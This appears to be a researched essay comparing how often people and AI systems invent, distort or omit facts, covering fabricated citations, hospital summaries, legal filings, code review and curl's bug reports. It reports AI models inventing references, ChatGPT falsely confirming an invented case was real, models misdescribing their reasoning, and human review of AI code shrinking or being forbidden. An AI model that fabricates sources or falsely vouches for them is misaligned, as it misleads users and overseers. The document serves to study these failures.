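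People and models may both misreport sources because they haven't read enough of them. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, cite an earlier estimate that scientists copy a substantial share of their references from other papers without consulting the originals. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that received only an extract from each source. When the researchers lengthened the extracts from 400 to 1,500 characters, the sources supported the model's claims more often. Longer extracts did not help the system find the right sources, and it still missed about 60 percent of them.

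### References to works that do not exist

Models invent references for the same reason that they invent birthdays. To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science. DeepSeek's model invented 14 percent of its references, GPT-5 invented 51 percent, and Tencent's Hunyuan invented 95 percent. The researchers used software to look for each title, then checked by hand 400 of the references that the software had rejected and confirmed 392 as invalid. Turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help, which is surprising, since a search can show whether a paper exists.

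The instructions required a fixed number of references, so a model could not stop when it ran out of real papers to cite. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test that left the number open. Among ten models, GPT-5-mini invented the smallest share of its references, 11.4 percent, followed by GPT-5-nano at 23.3 percent. These two also gave the fewest references in reply to the same requests, around 3,300 to 3,600 each, while the other eight gave at least 5,400 each. They may have left out low-confidence references, though the counts alone can't prove it.

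Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of invented references in that test, at 56.8 percent. It also had the lowest hallucination rate when Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark of factual questions. A model that readily declines to answer a single question may therefore still include many nonexistent papers in a reading list.

Some small tests have found no invented references. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which covers assessing products' environmental impact, expert reviewers marked no citations as invented for several LLMs, including Claude and OpenAI's models. The sample was so small that the researchers could rule out only rates above about 10 percent. A model that invents one reference in 20 would still produce ten real references in a row 60 percent of the time.

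In the tests by Xu and colleagues, models had invented 28 percent of the references they dated to 2000 and 99 percent of those they dated to 2025, a year about which their training text contained little or nothing. DeepSeek's model invented 2.6 percent of its references in computer vision but 52.5 percent in a miscellaneous category. When the researchers repeated a request, the models tended to cite the same famous papers but different invented ones. A recent date, an obscure subject and an answer that changes on repetition are therefore all cues to error, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account better than Schneier and Sanders's view that errors are spread evenly across subjects.

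Authors can delete a false reference before they submit a paper, so rates in published work should be much lower. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. Some real references don't match a known title, for reasons such as odd formatting or a source that databases don't cover. The researchers therefore measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models, and treated the excess as invented.

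| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| SSRN (working papers, mainly social science and law) | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. They attribute the rise to AI partly because rates were higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, with a correlation of 0.44. The count is probably too low, because the method looks only at titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference that such a search would miss. It had the title and venue of a real paper, but listed as authors prominent researchers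 who had not written it.

Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted some of a model's references without checking them. Senior authors on these papers had usually published less before 2023 than comparable researchers (62 percent less on arXiv), so inexperience is a weak warning sign. A familiar name in a reference is no reassurance, because invented references that named real researchers tended to name people who had published more and been cited more than those named in comparable real references.

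Editors and reviewers removed few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented ones remained in the published versions. Papers at leading AI conferences also contain invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, about 1 percent of the papers scanned. GPTZero, which found and checked these references, sells software for detecting AI text and so had a commercial interest in the result. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 affected papers from 2024 and 2025 at three language technology conferences, half of them at the most recent one.

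### Phantom references before AI

People were citing nonexistent works long before language models. Mogull quotes a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources in medical writing were sometimes misquoted and "occasionally even imaginary". In 2017, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described a nonexistent article, "The art of writing a scientific article", that hundreds of papers had cited. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference, and many had apparently left it in their own reference lists.

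Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 conference papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025, and 16 assistants spent about a month reviewing the suspicious ones by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, about one in 3,000 of all the references. Of these, 603 were untraceable and 136 were garbled versions of real works. On average, 0.89 percent of papers from 2020 to 2024 contained at least one invalid reference, rising to 1.61 percent in 2025. The earlier average can't be treated as a purely human rate, because authors had access to language models for the last two of those years.

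Some of the untraceable references look more like carelessness than invention. A 2022 paper cited a work with no listed authors, supposedly from a 2021 conference, but Xu and colleagues found no such paper in the proceedings. They suspect that another reference, which kept appearing in papers by one research group, was an internal document. A garbled title for a real 2020 paper appeared in 16 papers, probably because authors copied it from one another. By contrast, a 2025 paper cited "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the "Journal of Software Engineering", and such generic names with a plausible title are typical of a model.

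Other evidence suggests that outright invention is new. The computing-education audit confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from the most recent part of its collection. At the largest conference it covered, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Before AI, authors misrepresented real works far more often than they cited imaginary ones. About 8 percent of quotations in medicine were seriously wrong, while about 0.03 percent of references in computing were untraceable, even with the AI years included. The figures come from different fields and methods, but the gap is so large that they would have to be extremely unrepresentative for imaginary citations to have been the more common error.

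People can now spread references invented by a model when they copy citations from other papers. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works because other papers have cited them. An author who searches for such a title will find an entry and may take it as proof that the work exists.

### Hospital summaries

A discharge summary describes a patient's hospital stay and the care that should follow, for the patient's next doctor. The writer works from the patient's notes, so reviewers can check the summary against them. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the summary for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Doctors then checked this version and the physician's original against the notes, without knowing which was which.

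| Average errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI summaries contained 60 percent more errors, and omissions account for about four-fifths of the difference. Hallucinations were about as common in the AI summaries as in the physicians', and the small difference could be due to chance. However, some of the physicians' apparent hallucinations may have been true, because the checkers could not have confirmed something a patient told her doctor on the last day if nobody wrote it in the notes. A similar doubt applies to *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, an early comparison in which human-written summaries of research had a higher proportion of fabricated errors (28 percent) than AI ones. The researchers urged caution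 about that result.

Individual errors were about equally harmful on average, scoring 1.35 for the AI and 1.34 for the physicians on a scale from 0 to 7. Reviewers rated the AI summaries as more harmful overall, probably because they contained more errors, but both scores were low, at 0.84 for the AI and 0.36 for the physicians. Eleven errors, six by the AI and five by physicians, could have caused permanent harm or worse. Ten of them were omissions.

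A larger Dutch study also found that the AI left out more. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 hospital departments. In each pair, a physician had written one summary and GPT-4o had written the other from the hospital's records. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which was which.

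| | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Both reviewers would trust it | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Neither reviewer would trust it | 3.1% | 0% |

The AI summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, which helps explain why the AI summaries scored higher for conciseness and lower for completeness. Twenty AI summaries (6.8 percent) scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of those lacked an adequate account of the patient's illness and treatment in hospital, and nearly half lacked the plan for further care.

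The raters reported no hallucinations in the AI summaries, but they did not have the full patient records. They could spot a contradiction or something medically absurd, but they would probably have missed a plausible false detail, such as the wrong dose of a common drug. The correctness scores therefore show only that the two kinds of summary seemed equally accurate to the raters. The scores also don't show whether the lower trust in AI summaries came from missing information or from a style that some clinicians recognised.

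In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three emergency physicians with access to the patients' records compared AI-generated and physician-written notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. The model, a version of the now very old Llama 2, produced incorrect notes more often than physicians did (9.6 percent versus 2.0 percent). Very few of its errors were hallucinations, and none of those posed more than a mild risk. Incompleteness and faulty logic were more dangerous. The raters gave the second-worst safety score for incompleteness in 8.7 percent of their ratings of AI notes and for faulty logic in 7.3 percent. They never gave a physician's note that score for either problem.

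That study also scored the notes automatically for consistency with the records, and the AI's notes scored higher, 0.69 to 0.46. This ranking was the opposite of the physicians' ranking for the same kinds of notes.

The disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the study most favourable to AI. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, examined summaries for 401 newborns in an Indian intensive care unit. The AI summaries had 1,010 omissions, 31 unsupported statements and 43 contradictions of the record, compared with 2,703, 54 and 112 in the clinicians' summaries. But the system used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the AI summaries and to do the grading.

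The marking scheme also favoured the AI. It listed 72 details that a summary might include, and the researchers revised the AI's instructions 15 times using feedback on what it had left out. The clinicians had written their summaries during routine work, without such feedback. More than a third of their errors concerned vital signs such as blood pressure, which a busy doctor might deliberately omit for a baby who had recovered. In the AI summaries, a conventional program inserted the ranges of vital signs, not the language model.

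The article also reports contradictory scores for avoiding hallucinations. The AI scores higher in the results section, 0.95 against 0.78, but the clinicians score higher in the discussion, 0.738 against 0.692. The large difference in omissions may still be partly real, since a system that works through a checklist should omit less than a tired doctor. An independent human check of even a few dozen summaries would have made the result much more convincing.

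Doctors can edit an AI draft before they sign it. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a trial of 384 discharges in which physicians used some AI text in 57 percent of their final notes. Missing details were again the main concern.

### Court filings and legal research

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. Asking a model is an unreliable way to check. When Xu and colleagues had 13 models classify 100 academic references as valid or invalid, the models averaged 38 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A score that far below chance suggests a problem with the test as well as the models, but it gives no reason to trust the models' answers.

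The French legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, but large firms have made the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* article on Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading firm that admitted AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing.

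Charlotin's count shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If courts had caught 500 filings with invented cases, that would be 1 percent of 50,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.01 percent of 5 million. The count also leaves out any invented case that the judge and the opposing lawyer missed, or that a judge noticed but didn't mention in a decision. It can rise because more people use AI, courts check more carefully, or models get worse, and the total doesn't show which. The database also doesn't cover cases that lawyers misdescribe without using AI.

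Tests of legal research tools use a known number of questions, so they can measure error rates. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues ran tests in 2024 that put about 200 legal questions to products that look up documents before answering. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 percent, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so many of these errors were distortions of real cases, closer to the misquotations in medical journals than to invented references. No lawyers answered the questions for comparison.

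A 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI also tested lawyers, again with about 200 questions. Three legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, while lawyers working without generative AI averaged 69 percent. The vendors had chosen to take part, which may have kept weaker products out. The score combined an answer's accuracy with the quality of its sources and its suitability for a client, so a low mark could mean an incomplete answer or a false one. The result is evidence that lawyers don't make fewer mistakes than AI tools on such questions, but it doesn't show which group invents cases more often.

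### Omission, distortion and invention

Models seem to invent things much more often when they can't consult the source. When GPT-4 Turbo summarized clinical notes, it produced about one hallucination for every four summaries, no more than the physicians did. Models asked to list references from memory invented at least one in nine, and often more than half. People rarely attempt that task. A researcher who can't recall a reference usually looks it up or leaves it out, so the low human rate of invented references reflects working habits as well as honesty or good memory.

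People and models look most alike in their distortion errors. Medical authors and deep research systems both misreport their sources often enough that a reader could expect an example in most long documents. If 16.9 percent of quotations contained an error and the errors were independent, a paper with 20 quotations would have a 98 percent chance of containing at least one. Models did worse than physicians in two of the hospital comparisons, but both comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier.

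Omissions are harder to compare, because the count depends on what the checker expects a document to contain. Doctors comparing summaries with the notes found that the AI left out twice as much as physicians did, but a comparison using a 72-item checklist found that physicians left out more. A summary can also be short on purpose, and a reader with little time might prefer it without some of the details that checkers count as omissions.

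AI does worst, compared with human experts, on the errors that are easiest to count. A search can reveal a nonexistent reference, but finding a distortion requires reading the source, and finding an omission requires knowing what should have been there. Zhao and colleagues counted invented references, but they believe it is more common for papers to cite real references for claims those references don't support. If so, the published totals of invented references understate how often AI-assisted papers mislead their readers, and an audit that only looked for nonexistent works would miss most of the errors people made before AI.

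## What checking human and AI work costs

Someone who has to rely on a document needs to know its review burden, which is the checking time needed to bring the remaining errors down to a given level. This burden depends on the number of claims, the error rate and the cues that signal errors.

In an invented example, every check takes three minutes and always finds an error if there is one. Source H makes 1,000 factual claims and gets 50 wrong. It hedges 200 of the claims, including 40 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checks only the hedged claims spends 10 hours and misses 10 errors.

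Source M also makes 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, but it never hedges, so the reviewer has to pick 200 claims at random to check. Those 200 will contain about 10 errors, so about 40 errors will remain after the same 10 hours. If M gets only 10 claims wrong, the reviewer will find about 2 errors and miss about 8. That is fewer than remain in H's work, even though M gives no warning. If M makes 10,000 claims at this lower error rate, 100 will be wrong, and about 98 errors will remain after 10 hours of checking.

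| Source | Errors left after 10 hours | Hours to reach 10 errors | Hours to reach 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: 1,000 claims, 50 wrong, with hedges | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| M: 1,000 claims, 50 wrong | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| M: 1,000 claims, 10 wrong | 8 | 0 | 25 |
| M: 10,000 claims, 100 wrong | 98 | 450 | 475 |

H's hedges save the reviewer the most time at the start. Once the reviewer has checked all the hedged claims, the last 10 errors are scattered among 800 confident claims, and H becomes as hard to check as a source with no cues.

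The table counts errors instead of giving a rate, which makes the bottom row look alarming. Only 1 percent of M's 10,000 claims are wrong, the same rate H reaches after 10 hours of checking. The rate matters to a reader who looks up a single claim, while the count matters to an engineer whose design fails if even one of the claims is false.

H's hedges are also unusually informative, with an AUROC of 0.82. The confidence of the people Cash and colleagues tested was about as informative on sketches, but only slightly better than chance on trivia. Specialists' confidence was often a poor guide to accuracy too. If H's 200 hedged claims contained only 10 of the 50 errors, the hedges would save the reviewer no work, and H would take as much work to check as M. Some models now decline many of the questions they would get wrong, so M's complete lack of cues is no longer typical of AI.

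### Checks that ignore confidence

Many institutions check people's work no matter how confident those people are. Surgical teams count their instruments even if the surgeon is certain that nothing is missing. Auditors ask a company's bank to confirm the company's balance rather than take the finance director's word for it.

These checks can fail. In 2003, Atul Gawande and colleagues studied operations in which surgical teams had left an object inside the patient. In most of the cases where staff had done a count, they had recorded the final count as correct.

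Unlike the reviewer in the example, auditors take samples to estimate how reliable the accounts are as a whole, and the total volume hardly affects that estimate. If 200 random claims from M contain 2 errors, M's true error rate is probably between 0.1 and 3.6 percent, whether it made 1,000 claims or 10,000. The reviewer can then decide whether M is good enough to use, even though nearly all its errors remain.

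Breast cancer screening shows what routine checking achieves and how AI can change the work involved. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026). In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard double reading or to a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

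The first two rows below come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*, and the third from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
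| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. If that figure counts readings, the average fell from 2 readings per scan to about 1.1, so roughly one scan in eight still went to two radiologists.

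The trial's researchers set out to show that screening with AI was no worse than screening without it, and they did. The trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers by 12 percent, as several reports say. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031).

The AI in this trial analysed images and was not a language model. Like H's hedges in the example, it showed people where a second look was worth the time. The cue came from the scan, so the workload could fall without any radiologist getting better at expressing doubt. Standard double reading, in which two specialists check every scan, still missed about a quarter of the cancers by this measure, although some of those may have developed after the scan.

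### When errors are rare

The example assumes that a check always finds an error, but people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists. The radiologists missed 12 percent of cancers when half the cases had cancer, and about 30 percent when test mammograms were added to their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

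Nobody in these studies was checking written claims, so the figures may not carry over. If they do, a reviewer who spent 50 hours reading all 1,000 of M's claims might miss three of the 10 errors. The reviewer would find it easier to stay attentive when checking H's hedged claims, because one in five is wrong and errors would keep turning up. Good cues would then both save time and keep the reviewer alert.

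A lower error rate is still an advantage, since a reviewer who misses 30 percent of 10 errors leaves 3, while one who misses 10 percent of 50 leaves 5. But a reviewer who rarely finds anything can't easily tell whether the source is accurate or her attention has lapsed. Airports deal with this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners more to find and shows managers how many the screeners miss. An editor could plant false statements in a draft for the same purpose, as long as someone removed them afterwards.

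### When programmers doubled their output

Programmers usually submit a change to a product's code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers submitted between January 2024 and April 2026.

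The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines of code to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
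|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more code than before, but the volume of code grew faster. If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the company later handled 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled before. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

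Most of the extra burden seems to have come from volume. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging. They were no less likely to get a human review and went through no more rounds of revision.

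He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking for problems. The company was also a favourable case, because it gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects. The study shows how much human checking fell as output grew, but not how many errors got through as a result.

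*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or work on it. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it.

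Adding AI reviewers may not make it easier for human reviewers to keep up. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up, though people who were already struggling may have been more likely to adopt it. Some teams have given up human review. The paper quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid humans from reviewing code.

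### False bug reports, then too many true ones

The volunteers and staff who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have had to check outsiders' reports of security flaws in their code. Phones, cars and televisions use curl, so a flaw could affect billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported such flaws. According to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, 73 of the 477 reports received in the first five and a half years (about 15 percent) described real vulnerabilities, but the share fell below 5 percent in 2025 as AI-written reports multiplied.

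Three or four members of a seven-person security team worked on every report, each for half an hour to three hours. If a report takes five hours of work in total, the team spent about 32 hours per real vulnerability in the early years and at least 100 in 2025.

Checking times varied much more than in the example, where each check took three minutes. Stenberg noted in 2024 that the team could dismiss the worst reports in a few minutes, but a long, well-presented false report could take much longer to disprove, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The total number of false claims therefore matters less than the number that are plausible. AI made plausible false claims easy to produce, and it misled some people who believed they were helping.

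The project tried several ways of discouraging bad reports. According to LWN, a free-software news site, it asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and shamed them in public. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying for reports. Pull requests caused much less trouble because about 200 automated test jobs rejected poor ones before anyone had to read them. There was no similarly easy way to test a claim about a security flaw.

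Then the reports improved. In a post that API Evangelist (2026) republished, Stenberg wrote that worthless AI reports had stopped being a problem from March. According to daily.dev's summary, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities returned to 15 or 16 percent while the number of reports doubled, and nearly all the reports showed signs of AI. The end of payments may have driven away people who were guessing, or the AI tools may have improved. The two changes came too close together for their effects to be separated using curl's figures.

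Reports became more accurate in 2026, but this did not reduce the work because about twice as many arrived. For every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 failed to identify a real vulnerability. In 2026 there were about 200 reports for every 100 the year before, and about 170 of those 200 failed. Many of the 170 were still useful, because about 43 percent of all reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. But someone had to check the reports to find that out, and the team also has to write a fix and a public warning for each real vulnerability.

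The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that nothing had gone wrong as far as anyone knew, and that the maintainers had finally had time for other work. By the autumn, Stenberg was preparing a release with fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious.

AI tools' statements of certainty were little help in sorting the reports. In May 2026, someone ran Anthropic's model Mythos on curl's code, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours checking them and agreed with one. Another AI scan produced 45 findings, of which the team accepted 5 as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. One finding had the problem backwards, so the recommended fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. The same scans led to dozens of improvements.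 Other projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable flood in 2025.

### What reviewers know about the author

Reviewers of human work often know something about the author, such as her track record, before they check any claims. They may also be able to hold her responsible, and they can usually ask her questions. All three exist in some form for AI.

A track record can show whose work to trust first. Curl's first 69 payments went to 27 people, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, received 25 of the payments. A new report from him deserved serious attention however it was written. Track records work only if people can't shed a bad one, and people got around curl's bans by opening new accounts.

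A model can build up a longer track record than any person, but the record covers only one version, which the developer may soon replace. Users may also draw the wrong conclusions from it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answers. People estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, trained a small language model to imitate them, and used it to predict how much people would trust eight real models.

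They scored each prediction with a formula that gives extra weight to misplaced trust:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the person's belief that it would answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. When α was 1, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.57. When α was 99, as it might be for someone who needs to be 99 percent sure, GPT-4 had the lowest score of the eight models.

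Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can inspire false confidence, but the scores behind that conclusion differ very little, ranging only from 0.379 to 0.392 at the highest weight. At that weight the score is close to people's average doubt about the answers a model got wrong, so people would have given wrong answers a little over a 60 percent chance of being right, whichever model produced them. Seeing a model succeed once misled people because they expected it to succeed at related tasks. Llama-2 70B, for example, solved a problem about household saving but failed at basic arithmetic. These models are now very old, and the study did not test how well people predict other people's mistakes.

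Liability gives human authors a reason to check their own work, so it can prevent some sincere mistakes as well as bluffs. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and an auditor who signs false accounts can face a lawsuit.

A model has no licence or savings to lose, so liability falls on the people and companies that use or sell it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The judge who dealt with ChatGPT's invented cases in New York likewise fined the lawyers who had filed them. Under these rulings, whoever is responsible for a model's output is also left to check it. Stenberg has accepted this for curl, where people approve every change and answer for it, whether a person or an AI wrote the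 code.

A reviewer can also ask an author how she knows something. The author might name her source, remember a doubt, or realise that she can't explain the claim. Curl now uses a version of this test, in which Stenberg asks people to open their report with a short explanation in their own words and to expect follow-up questions. He reasons that someone who can't explain a flaw briefly doesn't understand it well enough to report it.

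A reviewer can question a model at any time, but its replies are less useful as evidence because it may misdescribe how it reached an answer or abandon a correct one under pressure. Asking the same question several times, in a new conversation each time, works better. Asking for a source also helps if the reviewer then opens the source.

### Errors that models share

An obvious way to check doubtful work is to ask a second person. If two radiologists each miss 20 percent of cancers and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 4 percent. If they always miss the same cancers, the second radiologist adds nothing. Similarly, a second copy of an AI model will catch almost none of the errors that the model makes consistently.

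Using a different model to check the work helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

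The researchers had no human answers to compare with the models', so these figures don't show that models are more alike than people are. People are also drawn to tempting wrong answers. The FBI's hair examiners repeated one another's unsupported claims because they had learned from the same courses.

Shared errors make a vote among models much less effective. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Weaker models probably also lowered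 the vote's accuracy.

The same problem affects AI systems that check other AI systems. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. AI reviewers at the company that doubled its output may therefore have missed some of the AI authors' errors, though nobody measured this. People and AI may do better together. Stenberg finds human reviewers much better overall, but says that AI reviewers often find another problem or two in a complicated change after the humans have no more objections.

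Repetition can also make errors easier to remove. Suppose that M's 100 errors in 10,000 claims are really 10 mistakes, each of which appears 10 times. A reviewer who finds one instance can search for the other nine. Checking 200 random claims would uncover about two of the 10 mistakes, and correcting every instance of those two would leave about 82 errors instead of 98.
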